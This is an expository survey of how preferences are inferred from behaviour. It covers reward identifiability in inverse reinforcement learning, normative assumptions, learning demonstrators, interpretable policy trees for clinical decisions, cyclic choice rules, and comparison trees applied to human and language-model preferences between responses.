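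The woman can cross her neighbour's flower bed in 2 steps, starting with a left turn at a gate, or go round it in 4, starting with a right turn. If each step has a reward of −1 and treading on the bed adds −4.2, the left turn has a reward of −1 and the walk across the bed −5.2. Adding a potential of −4.2 to the bed moves the penalty to the left turn, which now has a reward of −5.2, and leaves −1 for the walk across (ignoring discounting, since the walk is short). Crossing totals −6.2 either way, against −4 for going round. Both versions predict that she goes round on 90% of walks, although she dislikes treading on the flowers in the first and turning towards them in the second.

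Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much freedom remains when someone follows the noisy-choice model and the observer knows every choice probability exactly. The reward functions that fit all have the form

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the observed probability of action $a$ in situation $s$, $T$ gives the probabilities of the next situation, and $\lambda$ is the amount of noise. The function $v$ gives the value of being in each situation, counting everything that follows. It can be any function, and the choices contain no direct information about it.

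Counting the unknowns gives the same result. In each of the three rooms, the cat can stay put or move to either of the other two, so there are nine rewards to find. Its choice probabilities in each room must add up to 1, so they supply only six independent numbers. Three rewards can therefore still be chosen freely, one for each room.

Setting $v$ to zero makes the reward the logarithm of the choice probability. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator. It reproduces the behaviour perfectly but generally differs from the true reward. The estimated reward describes someone who likes each action for its own sake and has no reason to plan ahead.

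### What each kind of evidence can settle

Other kinds of evidence rule out more or fewer preferences. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues what remains ambiguous even with unlimited data. In the paper, the reward can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action, which creates another ambiguity. Suppose a bus is late half the time. A commuter who gains 4 from arriving on time and loses 2 from arriving late gets 1 on average. So does a commuter with the two numbers swapped, who prefers to be late. Both value the bus equally as long as the odds stay the same.

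| Evidence | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour in every situation | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Noisy choices of actions | Potential shaping, and how the reward divides among an action's possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with an equal potential at every starting point, and rewards for unreachable events |
| Noisy comparisons of segments of any length | Rewards for impossible events only |
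| Error-free comparisons of segments of any length | Rewards for impossible events, and the scale of the rest; in some environments, everything except their order and which are zero |

Segments are so informative because they can be a single step, or no step at all. If the woman at the gate could compare the left turn alone with doing nothing, her answers would show whether the turn itself bothers her. Comparing whole walks can't show this, because everyone who turns left then crosses the bed.

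Noisy comparisons can reveal more than error-free ones. Someone who never makes mistakes picks the better option every time, whether it is slightly better or far better. Under the noisy-choice model, how often someone picks each option also shows how large the difference is. However, this depends on the exact form of the noise, and Skalse and colleagues point out that many other kinds wouldn't reveal the size of the difference.

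### When the ambiguity matters

Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the aim is to find the best action in the same surroundings. A navigation program that advises the woman to go round is right whether she dislikes flowers or left turns. Skalse and colleagues find that nearly all the sources of evidence they studied are good enough for this purpose, but error-free comparisons are not enough when outcomes are uncertain. For example, if we know only that someone prefers a punctual bus to walking, and walking to a late bus, we can't tell whether they should take a bus that is late half the time.

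Predicting her choices is much harder in new surroundings. Suppose the neighbour replaces the flowers with paving. The woman should now take the short way on 88% of walks if she minded treading on flowers, but still on only 10% if she minded turning left. Potential shaping in its original form doesn't cause this problem, because it ties the extra penalty to entering the bed, and the penalty disappears with the flowers. But in the old layout every left turn led into the bed, so the observer can't distinguish that penalty from a dislike of the turn itself. Rawat and Rust make the general point that reward functions that match in one environment can predict different behaviour when the consequences of actions change.

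Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result. If a new environment changes the probabilities of some actions' outcomes, then for any pattern of average rewards for those actions, some reward function fits all the behaviour in the old environment and produces exactly that pattern in the new one. For example, if the bus starts arriving on time on 90% of days, its average value rises to 3.4 for the first commuter and falls to −1.4 for the second.

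This result applies only if rewards depend on outcomes. If the reward depends only on the situation and the action, nobody can shift it between a late bus and a punctual one, although the freedom that Cao and colleagues describe remains. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021), who identify important classes of predictions about new policies that are the same under every reward function that fits. An economist can therefore check whether a forecast depends on the missing information before trying to recover it.

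### Watching people in different surroundings

The estimate of 4.2 for the flower bed depended on setting the cost of a step to 1. Let the cost be an unknown number $w$, and let $b$ again be the cost of treading on the bed. Going round costs two extra steps, and the woman does it nine times in ten, so

$$b - 2w = \ln 9 \approx 2.197$$

Many pairs of numbers fit her actions. For example, the bed is worth more than six steps to her if $w$ is 0.5, but only about three if $w$ is 2.

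Now suppose that builders close the usual way round, and the only remaining detour takes 6 steps. She takes it half the time, so she must be indifferent between treading on the bed and walking four extra steps:

$$b - 4w = 0$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $w \approx 1.10$ and $b \approx 4.39$. The bed is worth 4 steps, close to the earlier figure.

The ratio doesn't depend on how noisy her choices are. If the noise parameter $\beta$ is also unknown, the records determine only $\beta w$ and $\beta b$, but the bed is still worth 4 steps. The estimate is fairly sensitive to chance, though. If she faced each choice ten times, one more long detour would raise it to about 4.5 steps, and one fewer would lower it to about 3.7.

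The new detour doesn't help with the left turn, because she still turns left whenever she crosses the bed. Cao and colleagues show that observing behavior under the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, can recover that function up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test by which two environments aren't different enough if shaping the reward with one potential in the first and another in the second can produce the same new reward function. The builders' detour fails this test, but laying paving would pass it for the left turn.

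The two sets of observations may also come from different people. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies experts who share a reward function but face different environments and discount the future differently. A shared reward function is a strong assumption for human preferences, because a neighbour who goes round a flower bed and another who walks across a lawn may care about different things.

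In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) let the program design the tasks. They divide the reward into a known part that is specific to each task and an unknown part that the person applies to every task. In parallel parking, the known part might reward getting into the space, while the unknown part includes a preference for not boxing in other cars.

Their procedure uses a series of choices to infer how much a person values each situation. In each situation, the person can stay or move to a reference situation whose reward is fixed at zero. The program adds a known reward or penalty for staying and observes the choice. If the person stays despite a penalty of 0.3, staying must be worth at least 0.3. Each task halves the range of possible values, so ten tasks narrow a range from −1 to 1 to a width of about 0.002. One task tests every situation at once, and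 the known rewards supply a unit of measurement.

Real life rarely allows such control over the tasks, so Amin and colleagues also prove a limit on the number of serious mistakes the program can make without it. The program proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one if the proposal falls short by more than a set tolerance. With 15 features and a tolerance of 0.05, the limit is about 2,750 mistakes. The program may never identify the reward function. For example, if the person faces the same task every day, the demonstrations provide no new information after the first. The program can then do that task but may fail in an unfamiliar one. The proof assumes that the person's demonstrations are optimal and that the person notices every serious mistake.

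An easier remedy is to assume that the reward of one action is known in every situation. This supplies the one number per situation that was missing in the cat example. The study of people who read fiction in instalments did this by setting the reward for stopping to zero. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong reference value makes the other rewards wrong, even though the model still fits the behaviour perfectly. If readers hate stopping at a cliffhanger, for instance, setting the reward for stopping there to zero makes the next chapter look more enjoyable than it is.

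### Preferences and ways of planning

The remedies so far assume that the observer knows how people turn preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ combined with a planner $p$, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. An observer sees only the resulting policy,

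$$p(R) = \pi$$

and has to work out both parts.

Any reward function can fit the observed behaviour, because some planner would ignore the reward function and produce that behaviour anyway. A woman who makes coffee each morning may like coffee and plan well, may have no preferences and make coffee whatever happens, or may hate coffee and reliably choose the worst thing available. The last possibility arises because if $(p, R)$ fits, then so does $(-p, -R)$, where $-p$ is the planner that does for any reward function what $p$ would do for its negative.

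Observing her in more environments can't rule out this reversal. If she moves to a house with no coffee and makes tea, she may be choosing her second favourite drink or her second most hated, and both explanations predict the same actions in every possible house. A robot designed to help her would need to know which was true, since she would either be grateful for coffee or be better off without it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any policy the robot follows could, in the worst case, fall short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

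The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function, and argue that the reply fails:

1. A computer can get the behaviour from any planner and reward function by running one on the other. This takes only a short extra instruction, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
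2. Given a description of the behaviour, a short instruction can turn it into an empty explanation, such as "she does this whatever the reward" or "she gets a reward for doing exactly this". Such explanations are therefore about as simple as any can be.
3. Reversing the planner and the reward function together also takes only a short instruction. Every sensible explanation therefore has an opposite of similar length.
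4. A sensible explanation is probably longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify the person's biases in detail.

The last step is a conjecture supported mostly by qualitative evidence. In one cited experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to include many such facts. People also disagree about which behaviour counts as irrational, so behaviour alone may not determine which account is correct.

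### How much the argument establishes

The argument depends on the programming language. In a language designed to express the right answer in a single character, the right answer would be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum, to be short to write. This seems fair, since a designer who could build in the right answer would already have to know it.

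The fourth step is the easiest to doubt, because preferences and biases together may be the most compact description of what people do. Even then, the sensible explanation would only roughly tie with the empty ones, which the first two steps show are never much longer. The reversal doesn't depend on the fourth step. The argument therefore shows that an observer who sees only behaviour and favours short programs can't determine what people prefer.

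The flower-bed records also fit a woman who enjoys extra steps, enjoys trampling flowers four times as much, and tends to choose what she likes least. In the model, her $\beta$, $w$ and $b$ are all negative. But the uncontroversial assumption that extra steps are a cost to her rules this out. It makes $w$ positive, so $\beta$ must be positive to fit the records, and $b = 4w$ is positive too. She therefore dislikes trampling flowers, provided that she plans in the same way about steps and flowers.

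Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions, and they think the way forward is to find a small set of them that is sufficient. They note that people constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. Since the argument applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Asking the woman what she wants also requires a normative assumption, because speaking is an action and the listener has to assume that she usually means what she says.

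They also consider whether apparent irrationality could be a sensible response to limited thinking time in the environments where humans evolved, which might provide a principled model of planning. They object that this model would be extremely difficult to work out, and that human goals certainly differ from what evolution selects for.

### Mistakes with a pattern

Most IRL methods use a much stronger normative assumption, the noisy-choice model, which treats mistakes as random. But human mistakes often have a pattern, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues showing that consistent mistakes lead to wrong inferences about preferences. For example, someone who means to go to bed early but watches another episode every night behaves the same way as someone who prefers to stay up.

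A model can fit the data well and still be wrong, as the flower bed example shows. Suppose that the woman would never knowingly tread on flowers, but on one walk in ten she is reading her phone and goes straight on. She still goes round nine times in ten, so a model with a step cost of 1 again values the bed at about 4 steps. The 6-step detour would reveal the mistake. The model predicts that she takes it on 55% of walks, but she takes it on 90%, because the extra distance doesn't affect how often she is distracted.

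But if the model can adjust the penalty for each step, it fits both records perfectly. The fitted penalty is zero, which implies that she doesn't mind walking farther, and the fit also gives her a mild dislike of treading on flowers. Both inferences are wrong. An analyst would notice only by questioning the zero penalty or by finding that she shortens her walks elsewhere.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations are rarely optimal and rarely fit the noisy-choice model exactly. Their results show what each kind of evidence can determine if the assumed model is right, but not how large the errors could be if it is wrong.

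### People who are still learning

People's choices also change as they gain experience. A new subscriber to a film service may try several genres before discovering that she likes thrillers, so her early choices reflect curiosity as well as taste. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) investigates this with simulated learners. For each candidate reward function, the program calculates what the learner would have experienced so far, how it would have updated its estimates, and how probable its next actions would then be.

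Watching a learner can reveal preferences that watching an expert can't. In the simplest example, two buttons each give an apple or a banana with equal probability. An expert knows that the choice of button makes no difference, so their choices don't show which fruit they prefer. A learner tends to press the same button again after getting the fruit it likes and to switch after getting the other. Another test used potential shaping to create four reward functions that produce identical expert behaviour. With fairly low noise, the program became almost certain of the right one by watching a learner, because the learner reacts to each reward as it arrives.

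The advantage disappears if the observer uses the wrong model of the demonstrator. On a 5-by-5 grid with 25 candidate reward functions, a random guess has a 4% chance of being right. After 181 trajectories from a learner, a program that treated the learner as an expert gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4%. Mistaking an expert for a learner was about as bad. When the program correctly modelled the demonstrator as a learner but used moderately wrong settings for how it learned, it often still gave the true reward function a probability of 20% or more. Giles and Chan say the results support letting people practise before researchers record their demonstrations. But practice also removes the early reactions that distinguished the four shaped reward functions.

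These experiments used particular learning rules. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer can guarantee under more general assumptions. One of their learners is "no-regret", meaning that its average shortfall per step, relative to the best policy in hindsight, shrinks towards zero. The other makes noisy choices based on estimates that approach the true values.

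| What the observer wants to learn | No-regret learner | Noisy learner with improving estimates |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| The probabilities of noisy choices under the true rewards | Impossible in general | Conjectured |
| The value of every action, up to a constant | Impossible in general | Guaranteed |

For the no-regret learner, the observer can guess that the learner's latest action in each situation is the best one, and this guess improves as the learner does. The impossibility proof uses a learner that always picks thrillers. This learner has no regret if it loves thrillers and gets nothing from comedies, and also none if it likes both equally, so no observer can tell these cases apart, however long the record.

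The noisy learner still watches a comedy occasionally, and how often it does so shows how it values comedies relative to its other options. The observer counts how often the learner chooses each action, then uses the noisy-choice formula to convert the proportions into values. The observer's average error shrinks over time in the situations that the learner explores, at a rate that depends on how often the learner tries its less favoured options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is a poor model of people with limited reasoning, since choosing in exact proportion to the exponential of each value requires knowing the values perfectly. So the observer can recover the strength of a preference only by assuming a specific form of noise, as with comparisons.

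### Estimating beliefs and biases together with preferences

Experience doesn't always correct false beliefs, such as the woman's belief that the way round takes 6 steps instead of 4. When it doesn't, a sign with the right distance could help. If she goes round more often after reading it, her false belief was probably part of the explanation for her earlier choices.

Some researchers estimate biases and preferences at the same time. Armstrong and Mindermann describe programs by Evans and colleagues that look for short-sighted planning and for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give too much weight to immediate rewards and later reverse their plans. If someone decides at noon to go to bed early but at midnight watches another episode, such a program can attribute the change to the bias instead of a love of television. It can do this only for biases its designers included, and it still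 relies on the assumption that the noon decision reflects what the person really wants.

A more flexible approach learns the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call one such attempt promising. The program starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit someone whose mistakes follow a pattern. This makes the reversed explanation unlikely, because a planner that always chooses the worst option is very different from a noisily rational one. How much the program can change the planner is another assumption. If the limit is too tight, the program treats biases as preferences, and if it is too loose, the program can treat real preferences as mistakes.

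## Decision trees that reproduce a person's choices

A decision tree can predict what someone will choose without specifying how much they value it. This avoids much of the ambiguity in inferring reward functions from behavior. A woman who makes coffee every morning may love it, or she may hate it and consistently choose what she likes least. A tree that predicts she will make coffee is correct in both cases. However, the tree doesn't include her reason for making it, so its predictions become less reliable when her circumstances change.

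### Policy trees with a memory

A doctor deciding whether to order a brain scan looks at today's test results and at what earlier scans showed. An ordinary policy tree can't use the earlier results unless somebody first turns them into features. In *POETREE*, Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022) built a policy tree that forms its own summary of a patient's past. They chose trees partly because many clinical guidelines already have that form.

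The tests in the tree are soft. A hard test sends every patient above a threshold to the right. A soft test sends the patient right with probability

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $x$ is the list of measurements, $w$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The chance of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along the way. A patient who goes right at one test with probability 0.8 and right at the next with probability 0.9 reaches that leaf with probability 0.72. Small changes in $w$ and $b$ change the predictions smoothly, so the program can improve all the tests together in small steps. To make the result readable, the researchers then keep only the largest number in $w$ at each test, which leaves an ordinary threshold on one measurement.

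Each leaf holds the probability of each action, a prediction of the patient's next measurements, and a short list of numbers that summarises the patient's history. At the next visit, the program feeds this summary and the new measurements into the same tree. The same test results can therefore lead to different decisions for patients with different histories.

The tree grows as follows:

1. Start with one test and two leaves, and fit them to the doctors' decisions.
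2. Replace a leaf with a new test and two new leaves. Keep the change if it improves predictions for patients outside the training data.
3. When no more splits help, adjust the whole tree at once and remove the branches that patients are very unlikely to reach.

Pace and colleagues applied the method to data from 1,625 people in a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease. They used a rating of the patient's dementia and the result of the previous MRI scan to predict whether the doctor would order another at each visit. In the learned tree, a healthy patient with a normal first scan gets no more scans unless symptoms appear. A patient with mild impairment and a shrunken hippocampus gets another scan to follow the disease. A patient who already has severe dementia at the first visit gets none, because the diagnosis is clear. These rules resemble published guidelines, which the program was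 not given.

A second dataset recorded whether doctors prescribed antibiotics to 4,222 intensive-care patients. The researchers measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability of the doctor acting to a randomly chosen visit where the doctor acted than to one where the doctor didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. POETREE scored 0.62 on the scans and 0.68 on the antibiotics, slightly better than a neural network with a memory, which scored 0.59 and 0.67. A tree without any history scored 0.53 and 0.50. Five British clinicians rated how well they could understand each model out of ten, giving POETREE 8.3, the tree without history 9.3 and the neural network 0.3.

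Pace and colleagues also looked for decisions that departed from usual practice. At 8.4% of visits in the Alzheimer's data, the tree predicted a scan with 90% certainty and the doctor didn't order one. Pace and colleagues suggest that doctors investigated 6.7% of patients late. But a well-calibrated prediction of 90% is wrong one time in ten, so some of these mismatches would occur even if doctors followed the tree's probabilities exactly. In other cases, the doctor may have known something missing from the data, such as the patient's fear of the scanner.

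### Modelling beliefs, or a new rule for each history

Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining by Imitating*, model the doctor's beliefs explicitly. Their method, INTERPOLE, represents a belief as a list of probabilities, such as 20% healthy, 70% mildly impaired and 10% demented. Each test result changes the list. The program learns how the doctor revises beliefs, which may differ from how the disease really behaves. It also learns a typical belief $\mu_a$ for each action $a$, and the action whose typical belief is closest to the current one is the most likely:

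$$P(a \mid b) \propto e^{-\eta \lVert b - \mu_a \rVert^2}$$

Here $b$ is the current belief, and $\eta$ sets how sharply the doctor switches between actions. Suppose the typical belief is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) for ordering a scan and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for not ordering one. If the current belief is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), its squared distances from these are 0.02 and 0.72, so with $\eta = 3$ the chance of a scan is about 89%.

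INTERPOLE has the same purpose as POETREE but isn't a tree. Pace and colleagues found that INTERPOLE captured the few scans for healthy patients and the frequent scans for mildly impaired ones, but not the drop in scans after a firm diagnosis of dementia. They also tested both methods on 1,000 simulated patients whose doctor treated anyone with a positive test in the last three visits. POETREE scored 0.99 and INTERPOLE 0.84.

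Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Policy Recovery*, argue that one rule for all patients has to be either too simple or unreadable. In their method, a neural network takes in the patient's history and puts out a small linear rule for the current visit only:

$$\text{log-odds of acting} = \theta_t \cdot x_t, \qquad \theta_t = g(\text{history})$$

A clinician can read the weights in $\theta_t$, but not the network $g$ that produced them. The table compares the AUROC scores from both papers.

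| Method | Brain scans | Antibiotics | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree without history | 0.53 | 0.50 | Pace and colleagues |
| INTERPOLE | 0.44 | 0.65 | Pace and colleagues |
| POETREE | 0.62 | 0.68 | Pace and colleagues |
| Neural network with memory | 0.59 | 0.67 | Pace and colleagues |
| One linear rule for everyone, without history | 0.66 | 0.57 | Deuschel and colleagues |
| Contextualised policy recovery | 0.72 | 0.82 | Deuschel and colleagues |
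| Neural network with memory | 0.72 | 0.83 | Deuschel and colleagues |

Contextualised policy recovery was about as accurate as an uninterpretable neural network. Its lead over POETREE is harder to judge because Deuschel and colleagues copied the POETREE scores from the earlier paper. The two teams prepared the data slightly differently, and similar neural networks scored 0.59 in one paper and 0.72 in the other. INTERPOLE scored 0.60 on the scans in its developers' tests but 0.44 in the table. Differences in data and training probably explain part of the gap.

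On the scan task, one linear rule for everyone did better than POETREE or INTERPOLE. Deuschel and colleagues point out that the task has very few features. A separate simple rule for each combination of features scored 0.71, nearly as high as their own method. Adding the patient's age and sex raised their method's score to 0.76.

### What a person does, and why

In the antibiotics data, the strongest influence on whether patients were prescribed antibiotics was whether they had received them the day before. The rules that Deuschel and colleagues recovered fell into clusters. In one cluster, 99.8% of patients had received antibiotics the day before, and patients in this cluster usually continued. In another, 99.3% had not, and patients in that cluster usually weren't prescribed any.

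The tree predicts doctors' behaviour well, but it can't show what they are trying to achieve. A doctor may continue treatment because the infection still needs it or because a protocol sets a minimum number of days. Deuschel and colleagues note that protocols rarely recommend fewer than five days. If the hospital switched to three-day courses, a tree fitted to the old records would still predict a fourth day, and so would a reward function that only rewarded continuing. A reward function that correctly weighed the infection against the side effects would have a better chance of predicting the new pattern.

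Some of the weights suggest reasons for the doctor's choices. Once a patient is on antibiotics, the doctor is less likely to continue them if the patient's creatinine is high, which can be a sign of kidney trouble. Antibiotics can damage the kidneys, so doctors are probably trying to protect them. But that explanation comes from medical knowledge, and the model contains only the weight. POETREE gets a little closer to the doctor's reasons by predicting what the doctor expects to happen to the patient, but these predictions don't show which outcomes the doctor wants.

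Hüyük and colleagues make the opposite complaint about reward functions. A reward function describes the goal of a whole task, so it doesn't directly show which finding led a doctor to order a particular scan. Someone auditing a hospital may need that information.

A rule can also capture habits that a cost model misses. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models of expert decision* (2026) studies drivers who tend to finish one zone before starting the next. A model with only learned costs between places had an error score of 0.0571, and one with only decision rules had 0.0573. Yet models without the rules produced routes that crossed between zones 11–18% more often than the drivers' real routes, while models with the rules came within 6% of the real frequency. Combining rules and costs reduced the error to 0.0533.

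### Asking people which policy they prefer

A doctor may not want a machine to follow a tree that accurately describes her habits, especially if it shows that she orders scans late. *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PASTEL, a method in which people compare whole policy trees that describe what an artificial agent would do. Their answers show what they want from such an agent.

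Some preferences apply only to a whole policy. A bank may want its loan rules to be fair across all applicants, but nobody can check this from a single branch. PASTEL therefore describes each tree by a few features, such as its performance, depth and number of leaves, and assumes the person judges trees by a weighted sum of these features. In an example from the paper, weights of 0.3 on the approval rate and 0.8 on fairness mean the bank cares more about fairness.

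The program repeats four steps:

1. Remove every tree that another tree beats or equals on all features, since comparing them would show little about trade-offs.
2. Choose the pair whose comparison would change the current estimates of the weights the most clearly, and ask the person which she prefers.
3. Update the estimates with the Bradley-Terry model. The program keeps three estimates at once, to avoid settling on one too early.
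4. Breed new trees that score well under each estimate, by swapping branches between trees and changing tests at random.

Milani and colleagues tested PASTEL with 20 comparisons on a pole-balancing task and 40 on a simple driving task with potholes. They scored each result from 0 to 1, where 1 is roughly the best tree available for that person's preferences. PASTEL scored 0.99 on the pole task and 0.98 on the driving task. Without breeding new trees, it scored 0.89 and 0.94. When the program collected all the comparisons before breeding any trees, the driving score fell to 0.72, because all of them were between poor trees. Using random pairs instead of carefully chosen ones made almost no difference.

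All the preferences in these experiments came from simulated users whose choices followed the assumed formula. Milani and colleagues report that PASTEL is robust to noise, but they create their harder settings by raising $\beta$, which in their printed formula makes the answers more consistent. It is not yet known how well the method works for real people, who may not weigh features in a fixed sum.

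### Trees that compare two options

A comparison tree can test the differences between two options instead of using a weighted sum. For example, a test might check whether the first patient gains at least 20 years more than the second.

Someone who prefers a cheap flat near work to an expensive one far away should choose the same flat whichever is shown first, but an ordinary tree-growing program doesn't enforce this. According to *DT-PBO* (2025), the simple solution of entering every pair in both orders doubles the data and makes the tree learn two rules for one preference. Using the differences between the options' features helps, because swapping the options only changes the signs, but the tree still needs one test for "at least 2" and a matching one for "at most −2".

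*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) nevertheless trains on every pair in both orders, with opposite labels, to predict how people rank responses from AI systems. Together with a symmetric scoring rule, this makes the predictions consistent. But the model adds up many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before, and the sum is much harder to read than a single tree.

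### A kidney rule that no reward function fits

Consider an invented rule for giving a kidney to one of two patients. If the years of life they would gain differ by two decades or more, choose the patient who gains more. Otherwise, choose the patient with more dependents. As a comparison tree, it needs only three tests:

- If the first patient gains at least two decades more than the second, choose the first.
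- If the second patient gains at least two decades more than the first, choose the second.
- Otherwise, choose the first patient if he or she has more dependents, and the second if not.

(The rule doesn't say what to do when dependents are equal, so the tree has to break such ties somehow.)

Suppose Anna would gain 1 decade and has 2 dependents, Ben would gain 2 decades and has 1 dependent, and Carl would gain 3 decades and has no dependents.

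| Pair | Difference in life gained | What decides | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben | 1 decade | Dependents, 2 against 1 | Anna |
| Ben and Carl | 1 decade | Dependents, 1 against 0 | Ben |
| Anna and Carl | 2 decades | Life gained, 3 against 1 | Carl |

The choices form a cycle. A reward function that gives each patient one number would have to score Anna above Ben, Ben above Carl, and Carl above Anna, which is impossible. Any ranking of the three gets at least one choice wrong, but the tree reproduces them all.

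Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these choices gives a misleading answer. The differences in value around the cycle always add up to zero:

$$[r(\text{Anna}) - r(\text{Ben})] + [r(\text{Ben}) - r(\text{Carl})] + [r(\text{Carl}) - r(\text{Anna})] = 0$$

The three differences can't all be positive, so the best fit makes them all zero. Each choice then has a probability of 50% and a penalty of 0.69, which makes the total penalty 2.08. Differences of 1, 1 and −2 would fit two of the choices better but raise the total to 2.75. The model therefore describes somebody who is indifferent between the patients and chooses at random, even if the person followed the rule without hesitation every time.

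A reward function can reproduce the cyclic choices if each patient's reward depends on who the alternative is. For example, giving the kidney to Anna could be worth more when the alternative is Ben than when it is Carl. But if the rewards can be set freely for each patient in each pair, a reward function can fit any choices, and it adds no information to what the tree already shows.

The cycle also means that the order of comparisons decides who gets the kidney. If a committee compares Anna with Ben and then compares the winner with Carl, Carl gets it. If it starts with Ben and Carl, Anna gets it, and if it starts with Anna and Carl, Ben does. Most people would probably object to this.

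Yet it is reasonable to ignore small differences in how long patients are expected to live, because doctors' estimates are uncertain. A committee could still ignore some of these differences by sorting patients into fixed bands, say 0–1 decades and 2–3 decades, and comparing dependents only within a band. This gives a consistent ranking of Ben, Carl and Anna, which a reward function can represent. However, the one-decade difference between Anna and Ben then decides which of them ranks higher, while the same difference between Ben and Carl is ignored.

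### Stopping at the first difference that decides

The psychologist Amos Tversky described rules like this in 1969, in *Intransitivity of preferences*. A person choosing between two gambles might compare the prizes when the chances of winning are similar, and compare the chances when they clearly differ. In a series of gambles where the prize rises slightly as the chance falls slightly, this person would pick the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles but the better chance between the first and last, so their choices form a cycle. Tversky screened volunteers for signs of this pattern before his main experiment, so his results show that some people choose in cycles, but not how common this is. Psychologists, including Michael Birnbaum and Roman Gutierrez, were still testing for the pattern in 2007.

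The cycle comes from the threshold. If any difference in life gained were enough to decide, and dependents only broke exact ties, the choices would form a consistent ranking. Economists have long studied such strict preferences, which they call lexicographic, after the order of words in a dictionary. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) cites several studies that looked for them in health care surveys. It also cites a 2006 paper by Emily Lancsar and Jordan Louviere on deleting "irrational" responses from such surveys, whose title includes the question of whether this is "a case of investigating or imposing preferences". An analyst who removes cycles from the data so that a reward function fits faces the same question.

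Some cycles are accidents. Someone who is indifferent and picks at random can answer three pairwise questions in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a cycle appears by chance a quarter of the time. The chance that the person produces a cycle and then repeats the same three answers is only 1 in 32. Repeating the questions therefore helps to distinguish a rule from random choice, provided the person doesn't simply remember the earlier answers.

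Fast-and-frugal trees also stop early. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues developed them to describe how people make quick decisions with little information. Every test in such a tree has at least one branch that ends in a decision, so a tree with three tests has only four leaves. In a well-known 1997 example by Lee Green and David Mehr, a doctor decides whether to send a patient to the coronary care unit. A particular change on the electrocardiogram is enough to send the patient there. Without it, a patient whose main complaint isn't chest pain goes to an ordinary bed. For the remaining patients, any one of a short list of other warning signs leads to coronary care.

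Once a fact has decided the outcome in these trees, later facts can't change it. Under the kidney rule, ten dependents don't make up for a 20-year gap, whereas under a weighted sum with positive weights, enough dependents always would. The kidney rule can produce a cycle because its threshold applies to the difference between two patients. The coronary tree can't, because it classifies each patient separately and always gives the same result for the same facts.

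A short tree often predicts most of the choices of someone who weighs every factor, especially if the options in the data differ mainly in one respect, so a good fit doesn't prove that people decide by following a tree. Pairs for which the tree and the weighing predict different choices, such as a large number of dependents against a gap of exactly 20 years, are much better evidence of how people decide than high overall accuracy.

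### What people and language models prefer in a response

In January 2025, Min Li used comparison trees to study how people and language models choose between two responses to the same prompt. The study used 2,448 pairs of responses from HelpSteer2-Preference, a public dataset. People had rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and had said which response in each pair they preferred.

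Li gave the same pairs to more than two dozen language models and asked each one which response was better. Every pair appeared in both orders, and Li kept only the answers that stayed the same. Of 34 models, 13 gave consistent answers on fewer than half of the pairs, and five on fewer than a tenth. Li removed the models that were consistent on fewer than 20%. For each remaining model, and for the people, a program grew a tree on the differences in ratings, using the logarithmic penalty to choose the splits. A depth of three tests worked well for most of the judges.

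The tree for human choices had helpfulness at the root, followed by correctness and then coherence. The tree for GPT-4o had almost the same structure. The tree for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, had verbosity at the root. Li repeated the analysis with 100 reshuffled versions of the data for each judge and found a similar pattern. The models that agreed least with people relied heavily on verbosity.

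The verbosity result is more informative. The helpfulness rating measures overall helpfulness, so we learn little about what makes a response helpful from finding that people prefer the more helpful one. But if a model's choices depend first on how much detail a response contains, that suggests a specific bias. The ratings are also correlated, and a tree tends to pick whichever of two related attributes predicts slightly better, so the attribute at the root may not cause the choice.

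Li also built a reward model, a program that stands in for human judgment when developers train or test language models. Li retrained the last layer of an existing model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, to predict the five ratings, then fitted a tree of depth three to the differences between the predicted ratings. On RewardBench, a set of tests for reward models, the new model scored 95.4, the top score in Li's table at the time, against 94.3 for the original. A smaller version rose from 93.1 to 94.5.

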